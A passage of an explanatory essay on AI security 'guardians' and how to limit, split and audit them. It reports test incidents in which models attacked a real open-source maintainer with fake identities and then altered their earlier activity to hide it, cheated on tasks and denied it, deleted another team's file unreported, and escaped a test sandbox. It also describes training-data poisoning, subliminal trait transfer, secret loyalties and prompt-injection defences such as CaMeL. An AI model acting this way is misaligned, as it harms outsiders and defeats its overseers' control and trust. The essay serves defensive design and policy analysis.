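The most serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI challenged agents to hack a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, all directed at real people or organisations outside the exercise.

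Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

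AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its intended limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with safety training didn't need that instruction.

A guardian would normally have its filters on, and nobody would ask it to break into a network. Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for that reason when it wrote about some earlier incidents of its own. But guardians will work for hours on difficult security problems, perhaps with far more access than AISI's agents had. If a firm told its guardian to recover a stolen customer list, breaking into a stranger's server might be the quickest way to do it.

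### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its earlier work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment just before the attack. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary that implied or explicitly stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

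With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it still attacked in every run with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked despite acknowledging, when asked, that this would harm real people.

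Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In one example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments always favoured continuing. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but this explanation is tentative because they had little information about the training.

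The same thing could happen on the accountant's laptop. The employer could ask the guardian whether it should read private medical messages, and the guardian could correctly say no. The employer could still find that it had read them during a long fraud investigation because it had concluded that they might be a cover story.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. Three of those four were newer Anthropic models, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing them, so they may be better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

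Models can also be dishonest about what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in another AISI test that July, all five leading models cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The security company Gray Swan tests something closer to daily guardian work. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, the company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't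 report the deletion.

The table shows some of the results from Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
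| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A guardian built on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat less often than the 62.8% measured in testing, because most real tasks don't offer such convenient shortcuts. But the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and a buyer may not know which model a guardian uses. Several openly available models were among the worst, which is a problem for a firm that wants to run its guardian on its own computers.

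Some guardians will supervise other AI agents and could side with them. Anthropic describes cases from 2026 in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. It wants developers to test for failures such as altering records and hiding a change to code. A supervisor that hid another agent's mistakes would be worse than no supervisor, because staff would believe that something was checking the agent's work.

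### Loyalties planted in training

Nobody set out to make the models in these incidents disloyal. An attacker who can influence a model's training might make it disloyal on purpose, for example by planting a trigger, which is a word or situation that changes the model's otherwise normal behaviour.

Planting a simple trigger in a language model takes little text. Language models learn from huge collections of documents, many of them from public websites where anyone can write. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), trained models of four sizes on data that included documents in which a marker word came before random text. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the marker. The attack didn't work reliably with 100.

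The largest model had 13 billion parameters and learned from about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016%. The smallest model needed about as many poisoned documents, though it had seen less than a twentieth as much text. If this holds for bigger models, making the training data larger won't dilute the poison. But gibberish is a crude result that anyone would notice. The experiment did not produce a guardian that ignores one company's break-ins, which would probably be harder to teach.

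A developer may not be able to find the problem by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data contained no reference to animals. This worked only when both models came from the same original model. Vendors commonly train a smaller version of a model on the model's output, and they could pass on traits they didn't intend to.

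A model's output can also favour one party over another without an attacker's involvement. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27.2% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. The extra flaws would put a Tibetan organisation at much the same risk whether or not DeepSeek intended them. CrowdStrike did not claim that it had, and suggested that they might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political rules.

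In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model had been trying to work out what its maker thought, and the company changed the model's instructions. Users found this quickly because they could see the searches. A guardian that took its vendor's interests into account might not leave such an obvious trace.

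In June 2026, Anthropic more deliberately put its own judgement above its users' when it released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that made the model less effective for some requests from AI researchers and developers. The model still answered these requests, but users could not tell that the restriction was active, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in its system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it apologised and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

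The restriction was narrow and Anthropic soon admitted the mistake, but the episode shows that a company can weaken a widely used model for selected people without their noticing. A guardian that protected a competitor's staff slightly less well would seem just as helpful to them.

Ordinary training can also go wrong. InternetUA mentions a study Anthropic carried out in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

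*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a leader or company executive could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person, and that those systems might then build the same loyalty into their successors. If a government's guardian agents had such a loyalty, they could let in that person's hackers while blocking everyone else's. No one has publicly shown that a deployed model has a secret loyalty like this, though the experiments make parts of the idea plausible. How well outsiders could detect one is a separate problem.

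### A legal duty of loyalty

A rule trained into a model is only as trustworthy as the company that wrote it, so some lawyers want the law to require loyalty, usually starting from fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put the client's interests ahead of their own within the relationship. A lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side has broken this duty even if the client wins.

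Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data about people should be "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should not use people's data, or design products, in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them. US Senator Brian Schatz introduced versions of the Data Care Act in 2018, 2021 and 2023, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. None became law.

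Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, apply the idea to AI in a project called Loyal Agents. The project works on legal and technical ways to make AI agents act for the consumers who use them. For instance, a loyal shopping agent would not recommend a more expensive washing machine because the manufacturer paid a commission.

A duty of loyalty would improve on rules that only require honesty. When Avast sold its users' browsing histories, much of the case against it concerned what it had not told them. Under a duty of loyalty, the sale itself could have been illegal, even if a privacy policy had clearly described it. This matters even more for an AI guardian, because few people will read a policy that explains everything the guardian might infer about them.

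Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so a company that earns its money by exploiting its users' data can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. The objection is strongest for free products funded by advertising. The vendor of a paid guardian has less reason to betray its users, though Avast also gave Jumpshot data from its paying customers.

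In the case of the accountant's laptop, a duty of loyalty would first have to specify whom the vendor must be loyal to. The accountant would gain nothing from a vendor completely loyal to the employer, but if the vendor owed that loyalty to the accountant, the guardian couldn't report the invoices and no employer would buy it. A more workable law would let the employer direct the guardian but give everyone whose data it reads a few rights that the employer can't remove. For example, the vendor could not sell their data, and the employer could not use their medical messages against them.

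### Would a loyal guardian protect abusers?

A completely loyal guardian would also help bad people. If a man buys a guardian for his wife's phone and it serves whoever paid for it, he can use it to stalk her by asking it every evening where she has been. A fraudster's guardian might warn its owner that the bank had become suspicious, or help to delete the evidence.

The stalking example is a good reason for a guardian to owe its main duty to the person whose phone it is, rather than to the buyer. The fraud example is harder because the fraudster is both the buyer and the user. But no human fiduciary has to obey a client completely. Lawyers may not help their clients commit crimes, and in most US states they may break confidentiality to prevent a death or serious injury. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take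 reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

A guardian can refuse to help with a crime without reporting it. It could decline to track a user's wife or delete evidence, and leave the police to investigate with a warrant, as they do with people who have no guardian. Some criminals would benefit, but most of them would have had the same privacy before guardians existed.

That argument is weakest when someone's life is at risk. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations about gun violence had alarmed its staff, but it decided not to tell the police because it saw no imminent threat. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Telling the police might have prevented it. But if OpenAI had reported everyone who wrote such things, it would also have reported many novelists and angry teenagers who posed no threat.

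The best compromise is probably a guardian that refuses to take part in crimes but reports its user only when someone's life is in serious danger, with a person making that decision. Users should know about this exception before they start using the guardian. Someone will occasionally get away with a crime, but that seems better than having every phone report on its owner.

An employer's guardian will never be entirely on the employee's side, and the employer should admit this. Before American company lawyers interview an employee, they give an Upjohn warning, named after the Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). They explain that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company may pass on whatever the employee tells them. A guardian could display the same warning the first time someone opens the laptop, and the accountant could then write to the hospital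 from another device.

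## Limiting what an AI guardian can see and do

Warning the accountant about what the guardian can read doesn't stop the guardian from reading it. Whether a guardian is hijacked, disloyal or just wrong, the damage it can do depends on its access scope: what it can read, change and send, for how long, and on how many machines.

### Five kinds of access

These five kinds of access are most dangerous in combination. A guardian that can read a customer list can leak it only if it can also send data out, for example by e-mail. The number of machines a guardian can act on also matters, because isolating one laptop for half an hour inconveniences one employee, while isolating 10,000 can stop work across the company.

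The table gives possible permissions for two guardians. One protects a person's phone and computer from fraud, and the other protects a company with 10,000 machines. The exact limits, such as a week or 20 machines, are only examples.

| Access | Permission | Home guardian | Company guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Check new messages, links and files | Automatic for unknown senders | Automatic for work accounts |
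| Reading | Search older messages and documents | Owner approves | Security staff approve |
| Reading | Open an employee's private webmail | Not applicable | Never |
| Reading | Open saved passwords | Never | Never |
| Changing | Hold a payment or quarantine a file for an hour | Automatic | Automatic |
| Changing | Cut a device off from the network for 30 minutes | Owner approves | Automatic, up to 20 machines an hour |
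| Changing | Delete files or install software | Owner approves | Two people approve |
| Changing | Edit its own permissions, instructions or logs | Never | Never |
| Sending | Warn the owner or security staff | Automatic | Automatic |
| Sending | Send a suspicious file to the vendor | Owner approves | Security staff approve |
| Sending | Fill in forms on outside websites | Never | Never |
| Duration | Keep what it has read for a week | Automatic | Automatic |
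| Duration | Keep it for longer | Owner approves | Security staff approve, for an open case |
| Machines | Act on more than 20 machines in an hour | Never | Two people approve |

Most of the automatic actions are easy to undo. If the guardian wrongly holds a payment, the supplier gets the money an hour late, but a deleted file may be gone for good. A guardian able to edit its own permissions could remove every other limit in the table.

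Approval works less well at home than in a company. A fraudster on the phone may already have persuaded the owner to ignore warnings, and the owner will then approve whatever the fraudster suggests. In advance, the owner could choose a relative who has to confirm any large payment the guardian puts on hold. The relative would need to see the amount and the recipient, but not the owner's messages.

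### Least privilege and expiring credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the rights that its task requires. A company can apply this by listing the guardian's tasks and the files and commands each one needs, then blocking everything else. For example, a guardian that checks invoices for fraud has to read the invoices and the list of suppliers, but it doesn't have to change either.

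An instruction in the system prompt won't reliably enforce these limits, because a persistent guardian might find a way around them, as Claude did with link shorteners. It is safer for the operating system to refuse forbidden requests, whatever the model decides.

Windows can give an AI agent its own user account, so administrators can manage the agent and log its actions, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). A newer feature, Microsoft Execution Containers, lets a developer declare which files and networks an agent may reach, and enforces those limits while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Build 2026* announcement describes it as an early preview.

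The software that enforces a limit can have flaws too. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype were given a hacking benchmark. The models escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting a zero-day in another company's software. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, but a guardian that is good at finding flaws probably still needs more than one barrier around it.

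A company can limit how long the guardian has access by issuing credentials that expire. A credential is a password or digital token that proves a program may do something. Suppose the guardian needs to list the programs running on laptop 417. It asks a separate permission service, which checks that there is an open alert about that laptop and then issues a token that works only for that command, on that laptop, for ten minutes. A thief who steals the token the next day can't use it, but a stolen administrator password could work on every machine until somebody changed it.

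Expiring tokens are less useful against an attacker who controls the guardian, because the guardian can request new ones. The permission service should therefore check each request against something the guardian can't alter, such as an alert from a different system.

### A reader that cannot act

A company can also split the guardian so the part that reads hostile text cannot act. In the earlier example, an attacker left a note in an online shop's log claiming the attack was an approved test. With a split guardian, one model (the reader) reads the log and fills in a form with the time, the machine, a type of event from a fixed list, and a severity from 1 to 5. Ordinary code rejects the form if it contains anything else. A second program (the actor) receives the form and chooses from a few permitted responses.

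In the Ghostjacking demonstration, the attacker's note persuaded the agent to change the shop's DNS records. The note can't persuade the actor to do that, because the actor never sees it. This works only if the form has no space for comments. Otherwise the reader might copy the note into a comment, and the actor would read it there.

The note can still mislead the reader into entering the wrong severity. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, 11.8% of injections succeeded even with fixed labels and other constraints. An attacker could use a false severity of 1 to hide an intrusion, or a false 5 to get an uncompromised machine isolated.

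*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. In the simplest, the agent turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results, so text in the results can't steer it. A guardian has to read what attackers write, so the whole system couldn't work this way, but the part that takes actions could.

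### How CaMeL fixes the steps in advance

Some tasks are too complicated for a form and a short list of responses. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles longer tasks by choosing the steps before any model reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose an analyst asks a guardian to summarise last night's alerts and send the summary to the head of security:

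1. A planning model reads the analyst's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the alerts. It writes a short program that fetches the alerts, has them summarised and sends the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the alerts without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the alerts and writes the summary.
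4. The interpreter keeps a record of where the summary's contents came from. Before sending it, the interpreter checks this record against the company's rules, which might allow only the security team to receive data from alerts.

An instruction hidden in an alert can't make the guardian send a copy to a stranger, because the program has no such step. But it might still change the data that a step uses. For example, if the program took the recipient's address from an alert, an attacker could supply a different one. The check in step 4 is there to stop this, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains.

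Other researchers have developed the same idea. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes checking the whole plan against security rules before running any of it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a home guardian might. The planning model writes the entire program, including its branches, before any model looks at the screen.

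CaMeL can't ensure that the summary is true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an injection can't add an action to such a system but can make its plan use a wrong answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a related problem called branch steering. Suppose a plan isolates a laptop if the reading model finds malware and closes the alert if it doesn't. An attacker who fools that model can get the alert closed, which may be all they want.

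The record of sources can also miss a leak. Suppose a plan sends the word "yes" if a secret file mentions a takeover, and "no" if it doesn't. Neither word comes from the file, but the recipient learns the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* concludes that, for some plans, tracking data is not enough without also tracking the plan's branches.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialised agents. Applying CaMeL to every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop tended to be smaller for more capable models, so it may be smaller still for models released since.

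Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to choose its steps before seeing any data. This could be a serious problem when a guardian investigates an intrusion. If it finds that malware reached a laptop from a server, it should examine the server next, but it can't unless the plan already allowed for that. The guardian could stop and ask a person to approve a second plan, though this would take time.

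When some agents couldn't find data for the requested dates or equipment, they returned data for something similar, and the plan continued anyway. A guardian that made this mistake could check Tuesday's log instead of Monday's and report that nothing happened on Monday.

CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants, and hid a malicious instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator included the summary, with the instruction, in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted input and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

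Multi-CaMeL fixes this by passing requests and untrusted data between agents separately. In a test with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

In this test, CaMeL could do little to make the strongest models safer. Without it, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would have meant completing fewer tasks for no measured benefit. But these attacks didn't adapt to the model, as Tenet's did in the Ghostjacking tests. CaMeL stops attackers from adding steps, however cleverly they word the text. That protection is probably worth completing fewer tasks for a guardian that can change thousands of machines, but perhaps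 not for one that can only warn its owner.

### Government advice on AI agents

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends many of the limits described above, including minimum permissions, credentials that expire when a job is complete, and separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. It also recommends checking permission for every request, because an attacker could exploit an approval the system gave at startup and never reviewed.

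The agencies want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs, and it should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. The agencies suggest that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person must also approve if the stakes are high.

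One of their scenarios could easily involve a guardian. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which might have been evidence, because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most guardians. But in its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", and it recommended increasing their autonomy gradually. A company could follow both pieces of advice by starting with a guardian that only reads work logs and warns staff, then letting it isolate machines after a few months of good results.

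In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority. A home guardian that read all its owner's messages would clearly go against this advice. One that checked only messages from unknown senders would follow it more closely, but would miss a fraudster who had taken over a friend's account.

In August 2025 the US standards agency NIST proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

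### Moving Windows security tools out of the kernel

Limiting a new guardian is easier than taking power away from software that already has it, as Microsoft has found with Windows. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began building a way for security products to work without their own code in the kernel. The change affected many products. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* examines a list of 2,069 Windows drivers and finds that at least 1,608 belong to security products.

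The new system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that Windows itself monitors activity such as changes to files, processes and the registry, and notifies the security product, which runs in user mode and can then block the activity. If one of the product's rules causes a problem during startup, Windows has ways to restore the machine.

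Most customers will have to wait for products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of 2027. Microsoft planned only a preview for Defender in early 2027.

These products may also keep their kernel drivers. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel protection. Before the launch, Tony Anscombe of ESET expected some products to run partly in the kernel and partly outside it (Geller, 2026).

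Security experts told Geller that products running outside the kernel might see less and react too late. Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches Windows programming, explained that a kernel driver can stop a new process before it does anything, whereas a program in user mode is normally notified only afterwards. Jeff Tang, a consultant, warned that malware and the security program would have an equal chance of stopping each other.

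The platform partly addresses Yosifovich's concern by letting products block activity as well as observe it. Microsoft's description doesn't mention network traffic, so some vendors may still need drivers for that. Tang's concern is harder to resolve. Windows will have to protect security programs that can no longer protect themselves from inside the kernel, and attackers already use tools made to shut them down.

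Moving security software out of the kernel makes a faulty product less likely to crash the machine, but it doesn't fix most of the other dangers. Attacks like BlueHammer would still work against a scanner with SYSTEM rights, a malicious update would still reach every customer, and the vendor could still sell customers' data.

Attackers can also keep using existing drivers. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* (2026) describes how someone with administrator rights can use a Defender driver to delete files from within the kernel, without exploiting any flaw.

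Many competing products will depend on the platform's shared Microsoft code, so a flaw in it could affect all of them at once. The platform is still a good model for an AI guardian. If the operating system reports selected events to the guardian and carries out a few permitted actions for it, the guardian may never need kernel code or SYSTEM rights.

### False alarms and automatic action

A security program can disable a computer without a kernel fault. On April 21, 2010, McAfee released a detection update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. On many machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's antivirus deleted or quarantined the file, and the machines kept restarting or lost their network connections. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and stopped treating less urgent emergency patients. McAfee withdrew the update within hours,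 but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

An AI guardian would also raise false alarms, and they could easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose a company's 10,000 machines produce a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The guardian detects 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The number of alarms is

100 × 0.99 + 999,900 × 0.01 = 99 + 9,999 = 10,098.

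Only 99 of the alarms, or about 1%, are real. Checking a day's alarms at five minutes each would take an analyst about 840 hours.

The company could let the guardian isolate a machine after every alarm, without waiting for an analyst. If the false alarms fell randomly across the 10,000 machines, about 63% would have at least one that day. The guardian would cut off about 6,300 machines, nearly all of them harmless, and do much more damage than most intruders.

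A guardian should therefore need stronger evidence to act than to warn. Suppose a stricter rule catches only 80 of the 100 malicious events but wrongly flags just one harmless event in 100,000. It would produce about 90 alarms a day, 80 of them real, so a guardian acting on them would wrongly isolate about ten machines a day. Analysts could review the less certain cases. The guardian might still catch most intrusions, because one intrusion usually causes several malicious events.

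These calculations assume that false alarms are spread out, but McAfee's weren't. A single mistake about a file that every Windows XP machine had could disable thousands of them at once. An average error rate doesn't measure this risk, so the company also needs to limit how many machines the guardian can isolate in an hour. Some machines, such as those that control hospital equipment, should be exempt from automatic isolation.

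Staff also need a way to undo the guardian's mistakes that doesn't depend on the guardian. For example, Windows 11's quick machine recovery can download a fix when a widespread fault keeps machines from starting. According to Microsoft, it is off by default on the Pro and Enterprise editions, so a company would have to turn it on before a fault occurs.

### One guardian or a hundred

The company could also limit the damage from any one hijacking, without changing the expected loss, by dividing its machines among several guardians. Suppose one guardian protects all 10,000 machines and has a 1% chance of being hijacked each year. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 machines a year. If 100 guardians protect 100 machines each, and each has the same 1% chance, the expected loss is still 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100 machines a year.

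The average is the same, but the chance of a disaster is very different if the guardians are independent:

| Chance in one year | One guardian | 100 independent guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Losing any machines | 1% | 63% |
| Losing 500 machines or more | 1% | 0.3% |
| Losing all 10,000 machines | 1% | 1 in 10^200 |

With 100 guardians, the company should expect a small hijacking in most years, but it will almost certainly never lose everything at once. This is usually a good tradeoff, because a company can rebuild 100 machines while the others keep working. The tradeoff is worse if an intruder can use those 100 machines to reach the rest.

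The guardians would probably all run the same model, so an attacker who found text that fooled one could send it to the other 99. Suppose half of each guardian's 1% risk comes from flaws in the shared model, and that such a flaw affects all of them. The chance of losing all 10,000 machines would then be about 0.5% a year. Running 100 guardians instead of one would therefore only halve the risk of losing every machine. A shared management console or update channel would cause the same problem.

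The company could use models from two developers, each protecting half the machines, but different models can have the same weakness. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, for example, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked a real person's project. The company can more easily make the rest of the system independent by giving each guardian its own credentials and updating the two groups on different days.

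Splitting machines into groups with separate guardians also makes some attacks harder to detect. An intruder who tries one password on one machine in each group may look harmless to every guardian. The guardians could share short, structured reports about such attempts. If they shared free text, an attacker's instructions could spread from one guardian to the next.

### Attacks that outrun approval

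Some attacks are too fast for a person to approve each response. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Wired. Most intruders are slower. CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, though the fastest took 51 seconds.

AI will probably shorten these times. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that attackers were using AI models to automate reconnaissance, develop tools and analyse data they had obtained. An analyst who took 15 minutes to approve an isolation might have been in time to stop an average intruder in 2024, but not a faster one.

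The company can solve part of this problem by approving some actions in advance. Under the limits in the permission table, the guardian could isolate up to 20 machines an hour without asking, for 30 minutes each, and a person would have to extend any isolation beyond that. An attacker who took over the guardian could still interrupt the work of 20 people an hour, but couldn't shut down the whole company. The permission service would have to enforce the limits, because a hijacked guardian could ignore its own instructions.

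Malware as fast as NotPetya would spread past a 20-machine limit almost immediately. For that case, the company could authorise one larger emergency action, such as blocking connections between departments for 15 minutes. The block would make it harder for the malware to spread, while people could still work on their own machines. An attacker might trigger the block to disrupt the company, so the guardian should be able to use it only once before a person decides whether to renew it.

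The need for speed doesn't justify giving the guardian every other permission. Reading an employee's private webmail won't stop malware that spreads in 45 seconds. Staff can decide whether to delete a suspicious file after the guardian has isolated the machine.

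## How an AI guardian could be audited

A company that limits what its guardian can read, change and send needs more than the vendor's word that the limits work. An auditor can ask five separate questions:

- Is this the code and model that somebody reviewed?
- What data leaves the machine?
- What did the guardian do?
- How does it behave under test?
- Who can change it afterwards?

We can learn little from a good answer to one of these questions about the answers to the others. For example, Avast sold data that its software collected, and it could have done so even if the software exactly matched the reviewed code. Kaspersky has tried to answer several of these questions for its antivirus software, but the US government still banned the software.

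### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative in 2018, after the United States ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. Meyer (2018) reported that Kaspersky planned to move its software "assembly line" to Switzerland by the end of that year and its data processing by the end of 2019. It finished moving data processing for users in the EU, North America and parts of Asia in November 2020.

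Customers and regulators can now inspect Kaspersky's source code, updates and detection rules at special centres. The company lists 13, from Zurich to Bogotá. Outside auditors check the controls that protect the development of its detection rules (SOC 2) and how the company manages information security in general (ISO/IEC 27001). Every six months, Kaspersky also publishes figures on government requests for data.

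In 2018 Kaspersky also supported creating a non-profit organisation to review its code and watch its employees' access to customers' metadata. The company's current summary of the programme doesn't mention such an organisation, but it cites a study by MCI and the testing company AV-Comparatives that ranked Kaspersky first among 14 security vendors for transparency and accountability.

Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* reports 60 product reviews at its centres in the programme's first five years, or about one a month. The company's detection rules can change daily, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong one day can't vouch for the next day's update. If each review had covered a different day's rules, the reviewers would have seen the rules for 60 of about 1,826 days, or 3.3%.

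### Why Commerce rejected the safeguards

Before the 2024 ban, Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and to add technical safeguards. The US Department of Commerce had based its case on what the software could do and what Russian law could require. Its Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the proposals would leave both largely unchanged.

One problem was that staff abroad, including in Russia, would keep "logical access", or access over a network. An engineer in Moscow who can log in to a server in Zurich can copy its contents, so moving the server does little by itself. Kaspersky's leaders could also change its internal data policies at will, and Commerce argued that engineers could get around those policies by designing flaws into the source code.

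The safeguards also didn't address the possibility of Kaspersky withholding detection rules from selected customers. A reviewer could approve every line of a rule and still not know that a particular ministry never received it.

These objections apply well to promises, but less well to limits that the vendor can't remove. Readers can't tell from the public notice how well each proposal would have worked, because Commerce put its detailed reasons in a confidential appendix to protect Kaspersky's business information. Commerce also said that none of the measures for protecting Americans' data was "completely effective", a standard that probably no security product could meet. A company choosing a guardian can accept some risk, but it should look for safeguards that keep working after an inspection ends.

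### Matching the program to the reviewed code

A reviewer who reads source code in Zurich still has to confirm that the program on a customer's laptop came from that code. Building, the process that turns source code into a finished program, usually gives a slightly different result each time, because the tools insert details such as the time and folder names. Programmers can remove these differences to make the build reproducible, so that anyone who uses the same code and tools gets an identical file. The reviewer can then build the program independently and compare its hash with that of the program on the laptop.

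This check could have exposed the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Malware on the company's build server swapped in an altered source file during the build and then restored the original. The stored code looked clean, SolarWinds signed the finished program, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. An outside firm that built the program from the clean code would have got a different hash from that of the signed program.

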